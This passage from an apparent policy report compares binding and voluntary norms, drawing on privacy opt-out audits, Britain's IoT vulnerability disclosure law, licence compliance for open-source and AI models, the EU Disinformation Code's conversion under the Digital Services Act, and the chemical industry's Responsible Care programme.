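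In April 2026, webXray, a firm headed by a former Google privacy engineer, published an audit of 7,587 websites popular in California, tested with an opt-out signal on and off, according to MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026). 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of the sites set advertising cookies even after an opt-out. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* gives failure rates of 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft.

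All three companies disputed the audit. Google told The Markup that it complies with the law and that the audit rests on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of its products. Microsoft replied that it stops sharing users' data for personalised advertising when it receives the signal, but needs certain cookies for operational purposes. Microsoft's objection to the method is reasonable, because the law restricts selling and sharing data but does not forbid every cookie. But outsiders cannot easily check Microsoft's account of what its cookies do. WebXray has an interest too, since Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that it sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations.

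| Signal | Date | What researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | October 2017 | Privacy policies that promised to honour it | 1.6% | *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* |
| Do Not Track | October 2017 | Large trackers with at least qualified support | 2 of 25 | *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* |
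| Global Privacy Control | December 2023 to April 2024 | Sites whose readable records all showed an opt-out | 43–45% | Hausladen and colleagues |
| Global Privacy Control | Published April 2026 | Sites that set no advertising cookies after an opt-out | 45% | 404 Media |

The gap between the two signals is so large that differences in measurement are unlikely to explain all of it. Legal backing probably helped a great deal, but the signals also differ in scope. A site can stop selling a visitor's data and still track that visitor for its own purposes, so the newer signal may be easier to honour. The legal duty also came with penalties. In 2022 California's attorney general fined the cosmetics retailer Sephora $1.2 million for ignoring Global Privacy Control. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of a binding rule, some enforcement and a narrower request.

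The growth of Global Privacy Control suggests that a legal basis alone was not enough for wide compliance. Hils and colleagues found that fewer than ten websites had adopted it in February 2021, when the privacy act had been in effect for a year, although the signal was only four months old. An earlier study cited by Hausladen and colleagues found that 12% of sites respected it in August 2022. That study chose sites by whether they displayed a "Do Not Sell" link, so the change in method may explain part of the later rise to 44%.

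### Why a binding rule left half the sites non-compliant

Hausladen and colleagues suspect that some businesses see little risk in ignoring the signal, which would make the expected fine small. Violations are also hard to detect. A user who sends the signal cannot tell whether the site sells their data, and a regulator must determine whether the site sells data at all, whether it is large enough for the law to apply, and what its records mean.

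Technical difficulty also affects compliance. OneTrust sells compliance software that handles the opt-out record for websites. In April 2024, 68% of the sites that kept their record in a OneTrust cookie registered an opt-out from data sales there. Among sites that used a newer and more complicated format from the advertising industry, 15% registered the opt-out, although the legal duty was the same.

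Part of that difference came from a single mistake. Raptive, which manages advertising for many publishers, had put the code that checks for the signal in the wrong file, so it ran too late on a new visitor's first page. Raptive fixed the code when Hausladen and colleagues reported the fault. The mistake affected 192 websites in the sample, and counting them as compliant would raise the rate for the newer format from 15% to 36%, and the overall rate from 45% to 51% at most. The owners of these sites did not have to decide to break the law for their sites to fail. Because one supplier's code runs on many sites, a regulator can improve compliance on hundreds of them by contacting that supplier, and Hausladen and colleagues recommend starting with big publishers for that reason.

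These obstacles would also affect a binding safety standard for AI. A company can fail to comply because it expects no penalty, because its engineers misapplied the rule, or because it reads the rule differently from the regulator. Making the standard binding directly addresses only the first of these causes, and only if somebody can detect the violation.

### Britain's rules for connected devices

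Makers of doorbells, baby monitors and other connected products often learn about security flaws from independent researchers. In a *vulnerability disclosure policy*, a company tells those researchers how to report a flaw and what it will do next. In October 2018 the British government asked manufacturers to have such a policy, as one of 13 guidelines in a voluntary code of practice for consumer devices. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act of 2022 turned part of the code into law. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers that sell consumer devices in Britain have had to provide a way to report flaws and say when the person reporting one can expect a response.

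Outsiders can count adoption by checking whether each company has a policy on its website. Copper Horse, a British security firm, has done so every year since 2018 for makers of popular products sold around the world. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results, most recently in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) and *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026). If the law had a large effect, adoption after April 2024 should be above its earlier trend. The third column of the table extends a straight line fitted to the figures for 2018 to 2022, before Copper Horse changed its sample.

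| Year | Makers with a policy | Trend from 2018–22 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | 9.5% | +0.2 |
| 2019 | 13.3% | 13.8% | −0.5 |
| 2020 | 18.9% | 18.1% | +0.8 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | 22.4% | −0.8 |
| 2022 | 27.1% | 26.7% | +0.4 |
| 2023 | 24.0% | 31.1% | −7.1 |
| 2024 (law in force) | 35.6% | 35.4% | +0.2 |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 39.7% | +0.8 |

On this test, the law had no visible effect on adoption. Adoption rose by about 4.3 percentage points a year while the norm was voluntary, and the levels in 2024 and 2025 almost exactly matched that trend.

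The fall in 2023 makes this conclusion less secure. That year, Copper Horse expanded its list from 332 manufacturers to 446, adding many obscure companies without a policy. The figures since then come from the wider list, but the trend line is based on the narrower one. Starting from the 2023 figure and adding 4.3 points a year gives 28.3% for 2024 and 32.6% for 2025. Actual adoption was 7 to 8 points higher in both years, which is consistent with a lasting jump in the year of the law. This comparison is fairer because it uses similar samples, but it depends on a single starting point. The 2023 count also had at least one error, listing Dyson as having no policy when it had one.

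The content of the new policies is better evidence that the law had an effect. Neve and Rogers record whether each policy also gives some indication of timing, which the British law requires. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of manufacturers with a policy rose from 107 to 163, and the number whose policy also covered timing rose from 42 to 97. Almost all the net growth (55 of 56) was therefore in policies that met both of the law's demands, whereas in 2023 most policies had met only one. Several companies also said why they had acted. Casio, which had no reporting channel in 2023, had a page named after the British law by 2024.

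The timing of the law's effect is hard to determine. Manufacturers knew for years that governments wanted to make disclosure policies compulsory, and some probably adopted one early. Early adoption raises the trend before 2024 and makes the law look less effective than it was. Growth after 2024 may make the law look more effective than it was, because some of that growth may be preparation for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has its own disclosure requirements, some of them due to take effect in 2026.

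The samples also kept changing. In 2025 Copper Horse added 68 manufacturers, only 16 of which had a policy. Without those 68, adoption would have been about 43%.

British law does not bind manufacturers that do not sell in Britain, so worldwide figures should understate any effect it has. Copper Horse's checks of popular products at large retailers allow a closer comparison. The table shows the share of manufacturers at the same retailers that had a policy each year.

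| Retailers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in the UK | 56% | 69% | 87% |
| Five in the EU | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| Three in the US | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In the year the law took effect, the share rose by 13 points in Britain, 5 in the EU and 7 in the United States. Britain's larger rise is what one would expect if the law worked, but each sample had only 41 to 70 manufacturers, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The US jump in 2025 is partly due to a change in sampling. Copper Horse began to look at no more than 15 manufacturers per retailer, which cut the Walmart sample from 29 manufacturers to the 15 most popular. International companies also make the comparison harder, because a policy they publish to satisfy British law is on their websites for customers everywhere.

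The law probably raised adoption by several percentage points worldwide and by more among products on sale in Britain. Compliance in Britain was still incomplete in 2025. Every popular manufacturer that Copper Horse checked that year at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, but six of the 15 at Amazon UK did not, although the law also makes retailers responsible for what they stock.

A count of policies does not show whether anyone can use them, or how else companies responded to the law. Casio's new page linked to a form that outsiders had no permission to open. Tefal's product manuals still gave the address of a policy that had disappeared from the web by 2025. Hoover stopped accepting new users for one of its apps on the day the rules took effect and gave the legislation as the reason.

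Adoption was highest among makers of connected devices for businesses, which a law on consumer products does not target. Copper Horse has tracked 48 of these companies since 2021, and 44 (92%) had a policy in both 2024 and 2025. Corporate customers often have security staff who can ask a supplier how it handles flaws and buy elsewhere if they dislike the answer. This pressure may encourage adoption more than a legal duty that few shoppers have heard of.

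## Licence conditions and unenforceable requests in open-source software and AI models

Britain's disclosure norm changed from voluntary to binding on a single date, but in open-source software, data and AI models, voluntary and binding norms coexist. Someone who shares their work can make credit a legal condition of using it, or simply ask for credit.

### How an open licence binds

Copyright law forbids people to copy, modify or distribute someone else's program without permission. An open licence gives everyone that permission, usually on certain terms. If a term is a *condition*, the permission covers only people who meet it, so anyone who breaks it infringes copyright. If the term is a *covenant*, a promise made in return for the permission, the permission survives a breach and the owner can sue only for breach of contract. The owner cannot sue anyone for ignoring a mere request.

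The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit applied this distinction to open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote free software for controlling model trains. The software's licence let anyone change and distribute the files "provided that" they marked their changes and met some other terms. Matthew Katzer's company, a competitor, used some of the files in its own product but left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of the changes.

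The trial court treated the terms as covenants and refused to order Katzer to stop. The appeals court held that they were conditions, partly because "provided that" typically creates a condition under California contract law. The difference mattered to Jacobsen because he gave his software away, and both sides accepted that damages for breach of contract might be impossible to calculate. A covenant might therefore have given him almost no remedy. Because the terms were conditions, he could sue for copyright infringement and seek an injunction, and the appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider granting an injunction.

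The judges also noted that US copyright law gives authors no automatic right to credit. An author who wants credit but leaves it out of the licence is therefore only making a request.

### Credit as a condition and as a request

Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes standard licences, makes credit a condition of its CC BY licence. Owners who use its CC0 tool instead give up their rights as far as the law allows, and some of them add a request for credit.

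Europeana, an online collection of material from European museums, libraries and archives, explains in its *Recommendations about sharing content online for professionals* that CC BY allows free reuse "as long as you provide attribution", while CC0 material is free from any restrictions. Europeana publishes its own catalogue data under CC0 but asks users to credit the institution that supplied each record and every organisation that passed it on. It says these guidelines are "based on goodwill, they are not a legal contract". Dryad, a repository for research data, also uses CC0 and asks researchers to cite a dataset as they would cite an article. Journal editors and reviewers can put some pressure on researchers to do so, even if the request isn't legally binding.

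When a project combines data from many sources, a request for credit is easier to manage than a licence condition. Europeana suggests simpler forms of credit for users who cannot list every source, and those users run no legal risk if they credit a source incorrectly. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, the user rybavery told the satellite company Satellogic that its licence was a barrier to using its images for training. The post, *Consider changing or amending the license to something with less attribution friction*, proposed that Satellogic stop requiring credit from downstream users and only request it on the first model's page. Satellogic kept the condition.

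No published study appears to have compared how often people credit similar works under CC BY and under CC0 with a request for credit. Europeana's guidelines give no figures either. The available measurements cover only binding terms.

The largest study is *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). It covers three *permissive* licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD), which allow almost any use but require anyone who redistributes the work to keep its copyright notice and licence text. The study linked 3,338 datasets to 6,664 models trained on them, and those models to 28,516 applications on the software-sharing site GitHub. For the few datasets and models that came with both a notice and a full licence text, it then checked whether the models trained on those datasets, and the applications using those models, kept the notice. Of 58 models, 16 (28%)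 kept the dataset's notice. Applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (6%).

These figures probably exaggerate how often people break the licences. The duty applies when someone distributes a copy, but an application may contain only a line of code that downloads the model when the program runs. Courts must decide whether a trained model counts as a copy of its training data. The search also looked for the notice's exact wording, so it counted a credit in other words as missing.

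Many developers had no notice or licence text to pass on. Among works labelled with a permissive licence, 4.2% of models on Hugging Face included the full licence text, compared with 91.9% of applications on GitHub. At least 907 applications use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model whose publisher left out the licence text, so their developers have no text to preserve.

The licences are the same on GitHub and Hugging Face, so their legal status cannot explain the gap between the two sites. The gap mostly reflects custom, since a publisher does not break its own licence by omitting the text. GitHub users conventionally put a licence file next to their code, while Hugging Face users pick a label for the model's description page. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the sites' designs shape these habits.

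### Responsible use in licences and in guidelines

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed using software licences to make the responsible use of AI "legally enforceable". Under the resulting Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), people can use and often modify a model, but not for listed purposes such as harassment. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion have licences of this kind, and Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma come with similar restrictions.

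The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, has tried both licence conditions and unenforceable requests. In August 2023 it released Dolma, a training dataset, under its own ImpACT licence. Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* states that "You will not use any Artifacts or Derivatives" in connection with the restricted uses. Ai2's argument for this approach was that licences "create enforceable legal obligations".

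Ai2 releases its OLMo language models under the Apache 2.0 licence, with separate guidelines. The description page of one recent model, *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*, lists the licence and describes the model as "intended for research and educational use in accordance with" those guidelines. Apache 2.0 itself allows use for any purpose, including commercial use.

Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* are worded as requirements rather than requests. They "govern your use" of its models, which "may not be used" for purposes such as fraud, harassment or political campaigning, except in scientific research. Ai2 nowhere calls them non-binding. But someone who downloads the model already has permission to use it under Apache 2.0, and may never have agreed to any other terms. Ai2 also reserves the right to end a user's access, which would be hard to do once the weights are on that person's own computer.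 The guidelines therefore seem to have less legal force than their wording suggests, like the unenforceable noncompetes that many workers believe are binding.

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, also under Apache 2.0 and with a separate usage policy. The *USAGE POLICY* for the smaller model is two sentences long and requires only that "you agree to comply with all applicable law". OpenAI says the licence's broad permissions are "subject to" this policy. This is the language of a binding agreement, but it adds no obligation, because users have to obey the law anyway.

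The three texts differ in their demands as well as their force, so a lower rate of misuse for Dolma than for gpt-oss, for example, would not show that binding terms work better. Nobody has published such rates. Tools for tracking whether people obey use restrictions are "severely lacking", according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*. Software can detect that a program contains a particular model but is much worse at detecting what the program is for.

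Even a licensor who found a violation might struggle in court. Henderson and Lemley, whom Jewitt and colleagues cite, argue that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally fragile. Conditions in a copyright licence also depend on copyright covering the model's weights. If it does not, people need no permission to copy the weights and lose nothing by breaking the conditions.

### How restrictive terms disappear

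Researchers can at least check whether people who reuse a model pass on its restrictions. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected the licence labels of 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models. They also searched GitHub for code that used the more popular models, and found about 136,000 repositories (project folders) that load at least one of 6,999 models. The second column of the table shows how often a repository had the same type of licence as the model it used. The third shows how common that type was among all the repository licences in the study.

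| Model's licence type | Repositories with the same type | Share of all repository licences |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% | 0.2% |

*Copyleft* licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it, with its source code, under the same terms. *Share-alike* is a weaker form of the same duty.

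About nine in ten repository licences are permissive anyway, so the high figure for permissive licences does not show that developers respect them. But repositories that used a copyleft model had a copyleft licence four times as often as expected from the overall share of copyleft licences. Fear of enforcement may contribute, because owners of GPL software sometimes sue. In 2024, a French appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for GPL violations. There may also be a selection effect, if developers who like copyleft prefer copyleft models.

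The 25.3% figure does not measure GPL compliance. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that how software licence rules apply to AI models "remains unsettled", so the GPL may not cover a program that only loads a model. The figure also leaves out the GPL's main practical requirement, that distributors of modified software provide its source code.

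Jewitt and colleagues report that 35.5% of links between a model and a repository (128,568 of 362,424) violate the model's licence. In about 85% of these alleged violations, the model has an AI-specific licence and the repository has a permissive one. But they also read AI-specific licences as allowing an application's own code to have a different licence if the developer includes the model's original terms. Few repositories contained an AI-specific licence, so most developers apparently did not include those terms, though a developer who never distributes the model may not have to.

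The result therefore depends heavily on how one reads these licences. Two older sets of compatibility rules, designed for ordinary software, flagged only 1.1% and 3.2% of the links. Excluding violations that involve AI-specific models reduces the study's own figure from 35.5% to about 5%.

Fine-tuned models provide a better test. Developers who fine-tune a model train it further and often publish the altered weights, which clearly means distributing a version of the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The licence label changed in 15% of cases, mostly to a more permissive licence. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires people to give a copy of the agreement to everyone who receives a modified version. When developers changed a Gemma label, they most often replaced it with Apache 2.0 or MIT.

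That 15% is an average over all models. Developers who start from a permissively licensed model have little reason to change the label, so the rate for restrictive licences is probably higher. Even if each developer had an 85% chance of passing on a restriction, it would survive four rounds of reuse only 52% of the time (0.85⁴).

The study's explanation is that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness may matter as much, since about 30% of the description pages for derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and software may have filled in some of the licences without the publisher thinking about them.

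These findings show that making a term binding does not preserve it when detection is difficult and lawsuits are rare. The economic account of compliance predicts this. The obligation account can explain it only if many developers never read the terms, which is plausible on a site where most people see just a label. The data do not show whether a request would have done better or worse. Some AI companies' crawlers obeyed a complete ban in robots.txt, which had no legal force, although that request was much easier for a machine to read and follow.

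No study isolates the effect of calling a norm non-binding. A data repository could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning similar datasets to CC BY or to CC0 with a request for credit, and counting citations. An AI developer could publish the same list of prohibited uses as licence terms for some models and as guidelines for others, but would have trouble measuring misuse.

### Restrictive terms and uptake

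Binding restrictions can also put people off using a work. In April 2024, eight months after releasing Dolma, Ai2 replaced Dolma's ImpACT licence with one that mainly requires credit. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had found unexpected uses for the data, such as training multilingual models, and that their feedback showed a need for a more flexible licence.

RAIL licences may also have become less common. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that two types of RAIL licence covered 24% of the licensed models on Hugging Face. A year later, McDuff and colleagues put the share of all licences with use restrictions at 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. The size of any fall is uncertain, because the two studies may have classified licences differently and Jewitt and colleagues put the share of AI-specific licences at 19% in April 2025.

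Similarly, models on Hugging Face with permissive licences attracted the most activity, those with restrictive licences less, and those without any licence the least. This is only a correlation. Many unlicensed models are probably tests or abandoned projects, and developers who want a large community may choose a permissive licence to attract one.

Licence restrictions evidently don't deter every developer. At least 30% of the links between models and repositories that Jewitt and colleagues checked began with a model under an AI-specific licence. Developers may accept the restrictions because the models are good, or because they don't expect anyone to enforce them. If they don't expect enforcement, stricter enforcement would improve compliance among some users and drive others to permissively licensed models, which already make up 63% of the licensed models in that study.

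## Industry codes and what happened when their status changed

If an industry code lets signatories drop individual commitments, a company can leave the ones it dislikes, much as a developer who dislikes the licence on one AI model can build on another. Large online platforms dropped commitments from the EU's code on disinformation in January 2025, when the EU was about to attach legal consequences to it.

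### The Disinformation Code as a voluntary text

Technology and advertising companies agreed on the first EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The European Commission found shortcomings in it and published guidance on how to fix them. In June 2022, 34 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, signed a stronger version. According to Euronews (2024), the new version contained 44 commitments and 128 measures, and platforms chose which to accept. A signatory that left out a measure as irrelevant to its services had to explain why in a public "subscription document".

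Platforms kept these promises only in part. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, analysed the platforms' first reports, from early 2023, and found that much of the data was missing, incomplete or unreliable. Some later claims were plainly misleading. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), from a network of European fact-checking organisations, recalls that YouTube once listed "EU-based" partners that worked in Myanmar, Brazil and Indonesia. Microsoft cited a single agreement with the news agency AFP 41 times. At LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the number of items that fact-checkers reviewed fell from 252 in the first report to 146 and then 106, all while LinkedIn was still committed to fact-checking. (EFCSN has a stake in the matter, since many fact-checkers depend on money from platforms.)

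### What conversion changed

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include disinformation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports preliminary findings that Meta failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Meta could face a fine if the Commission confirms them.

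The 2022 code's drafters meant it to become a code of conduct under this law. The signatories requested the conversion in October 2024, and the Commission and a board of national regulators approved it the following February (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). It took effect on 1 July 2025.

Since then, independent auditors have had to check every year whether the very large platforms keep the commitments they signed. A platform has one month to respond to a negative finding. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark for the DSA's duty to reduce risks, so a platform that fully follows it can more easily show that it meets that duty, much as signatories of the GPAI Code can under the AI Act. A platform that doesn't sign must show that its own measures work equally well.

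The signatories made only technical amendments to the text and small changes to the preamble, according to the Transparency Centre's *The Code*, on the code's official website. They can still drop commitments or withdraw, and new members can still join. QuotaClimat, a French group that monitors climate coverage, joined in October 2026 (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*).

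The Commission also kept calling the code voluntary, even in the title of its announcement, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025). The code's stated status therefore stayed much the same while the legal consequences of signing grew, so the case is a better test of those consequences than of the word "voluntary". Some readers, however, took conversion to mean more than it did. One signatory, the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International, described the new code as "legally binding" in the same report that explains why platforms need not join it.

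### What the platforms dropped

In January 2025, platforms submitted new subscription documents for the converted code. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compares these with the 2022 documents. It counts 132 measures that a service could accept. The average service accepted 77 of them in 2022 and 53 in 2025, a fall of 31%. Each total below is the sum of the report's counts for one company's services.

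| Company | Services | Measures accepted in 2022 | January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing Search, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All four | 11 services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

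Microsoft alone accounts for nearly half of the 264 measures dropped. The cuts also varied a great deal by subject.

| Subject | Average per service, 2022 | January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Keeping advertising away from disinformation | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
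| Tools and information for users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
| The code's transparency website | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| The code's permanent task force | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

Platforms cut the code's substantive measures by more than the overall 31%. Three of these subjects (monitoring, the website and the task force) concern running the code, and platforms cut measures on those by 13%. They cut the rest by 44%. By January 2025, more than half of the measures an average service had accepted were administrative. Meanwhile, the number of signatories rose from 34 to 42, so adoption measured by membership grew.

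The companies gave various reasons. Google said the fact-checking commitments were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube. LinkedIn called them disproportionate to its risk profile, although its 2024 risk assessment rated election misinformation a high risk and listed outside fact-checkers among its safeguards. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the political advertising measures, saying they ban such advertisements. Meta kept most of its fact-checking commitments but said it might revise them as it introduced Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* reports that TikTok would keep certain fact-checking measures only if similar services did the same.

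### Did the legal consequences cause the cuts?

LinkedIn came closest to blaming audits, citing "auditing challenges" when it dropped commitments on media literacy and safe design and arguing that such terms were too vague. Democracy Reporting International finds this argument weak because the code attaches specific indicators to each commitment, such as how many times users saw a media literacy tool. A company's lawyers could still worry about how an auditor would judge whether it had promoted "critical thinking". EFCSN says more bluntly that YouTube never took real steps to keep its fact-checking promises and could avoid an audit of them by leaving.

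The timing also fits, because Google's services were still signed up to most of the fact-checking measures in late 2024 and dropped them in the documents that supported the conversion. X (formerly Twitter) had left the code in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and Google did not follow then. X's exit may still have mattered, because TikTok's condition shows that at least one company did not want to carry a burden its rivals had escaped, as in the stag hunt described earlier.

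The differences between services fit less well. The audits cover platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists Search and YouTube among the company's designated services, but not its advertising business. Yet Google Advertising dropped 39% of its measures, compared with 25% at YouTube and 21% at Search. Google's ban on political advertisements probably explains much of this. The company announced the ban in November 2024 because of a separate EU regulation, so part of the decline is unrelated to the code's status. Without the political measures, the overall cut would be 28%.

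Meta's services offer a closer comparison. WhatsApp and Messenger, which in principle fell outside the DSA's scope, dropped 9% of their measures, while Facebook and Instagram, which faced audits, dropped 15%. We would expect this pattern if audits mattered, but the 9% represents only six measures.

American politics is the main rival explanation. Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's US fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025, two weeks before the Commission published the new documents. One expert interviewed for *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025) saw US technology companies turning to the new administration to escape transparency and responsibility. Political pressure would explain why fact-checking, which its American critics call censorship, was cut most. It does not explain why Meta cut least, or why Microsoft's advertising business dropped commitments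 as uncontroversial as sharing best practices.

Another EU code provides a partial check. On 20 January 2025 the Commission gave the same legal status to a code on illegal hate speech. The political climate was the same, and signatories faced the same kind of audit. But platforms did not abandon that code, and even X is a signatory, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). So neither American politics nor auditing is enough by itself to make platforms leave a code.

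The hate speech code probably adds less to existing law than the disinformation code does. Its signatories promise to review at least half of the notices from monitoring organisations within 24 hours, and the DSA already obliges platforms to handle notices of illegal content. Much disinformation is legal, so the disinformation code's commitment to pay fact-checkers across the EU goes further beyond what the law requires. If this is right, legal consequences deter companies from taking part mainly when a code is demanding, which is another example of the trade-off between depth and participation.

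Conversion is the most convincing explanation for the timing of the cuts. The advertising regulation and American politics probably influenced which measures were cut.

### Conduct after conversion

A platform that drops a commitment does not necessarily change what it does. Suppose it has signed 100 measures and carries out 50. It then drops 40, including 5 it was carrying out, and stops doing those 5. Its compliance rate rises from 50% to 75% (45 of 60) even though it does slightly less than before, so a higher rate can accompany a decline in conduct. If audits then push it to carry out 10 more measures, it will carry out 55, more than it did under the longer list. Legal consequences can therefore reduce signing and still improve conduct.

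Even before the conversion, what platforms signed was only loosely related to how they behaved. *Accountability in name only* (2026) surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries about 50 agreements with platforms. On average, the fact-checkers rated their experience with Meta and Google as good or fair, with Bing as mostly poor, and with TikTok as poor or very poor. Yet Google left the fact-checking chapter, while TikTok kept part of it. The ratings for companies other than Meta are less reliable, because 36 of the 50 agreements were with Facebook or Instagram.

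In one case, a real change followed the withdrawal. Google Search used to show short summaries of fact-checks when people searched for a debunked claim. By Google's count, these appeared over 120 million times in the EU every six months. Google announced in June 2025 that it would retire them, five months after dropping its fact-checking commitments and a few weeks before the conversion. The change was not specific to Europe, so the withdrawal may not have caused it. But if Google had kept its commitments, it would have had to explain the decision to an auditor.

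By contrast, Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), which covers the first six months after conversion, still follows the company's subscription of January 2025. Facebook's entry on the Transparency Centre website describes continuing work with independent fact-checkers in the EU. Elsewhere, Meta is moving away from fact-checkers. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries.

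The contrast suggests that European law is restraining Meta, as *Accountability in name only* also concludes. The code's contribution is harder to judge, since the DSA would require Meta to reduce the risks of disinformation even if it had never signed. X has had the same duty, but it doesn't belong to the code and relies on Community Notes in Europe. That might mean that signing makes a difference, or only that the company that values fact-checking least left first.

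Nobody has yet published a systematic comparison of platforms' conduct before and after the conversion. The survey of fact-checkers accompanied an analysis of platform reports from 2024 and early 2025, and EFCSN's ratings cover late 2024. Audits should eventually help, but this year's reports were still coming out on 1 December 2026 (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

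Such audits can find fault. Ernst & Young audited YouTube's commitments under the hate speech code from 20 January to 31 May 2025 and made recommendations on two of them, both about reviewing and removing illegal content. But Stephan Mündges of EFCSN told Jahangir that platforms have considerable room to set the benchmarks that auditors use, and the European think tank interface notes that there is no consistent way to judge the quality of an audit.

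### Responsible Care

Researchers have had more time to study what companies do after signing older codes. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to principles and management practices on pollution and safety. As with the White House AI commitments, no outsider verified that members followed through, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

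*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. The study used the US government's inventory of toxic emissions for more than 3,000 chemical plants, weighted the emissions by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to take part. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly.

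Heavier polluters were more likely to join this programme, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a shared label. This selection effect is the opposite of the one in most earlier cases. Comparing members' emissions with non-members' would have made the programme look less effective than it was, so King and Lenox looked at improvement over time.

Later work with more data found worse results for pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Of those firms, 140 took part in Responsible Care. After accounting for firms' choice to join, they estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent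 to losing roughly four years of progress.

But the same two researchers found in a companion study that participation reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants. One possible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company and impossible to hide, whereas slightly higher emissions cost it little. If so, a promise without sanctions may work for risks the company already has reason to fear. Whatever the reason, a single verdict on whether the code "worked" would be misleading.

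Responsible Care had no binding version for comparison, but it shows that a company can make a public commitment, keep its membership for years and pollute more than it otherwise would have. The association later required members to be certified by outside auditors, which was similar to the EU's change to the Disinformation Code.

### Comply or explain

British company law took a different approach to optional norms. Since the 1990s, the London Stock Exchange's listing rules have required companies to state whether they follow a corporate governance code. The code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chairman and chief executive. A company may depart from the code, but it must explain why.

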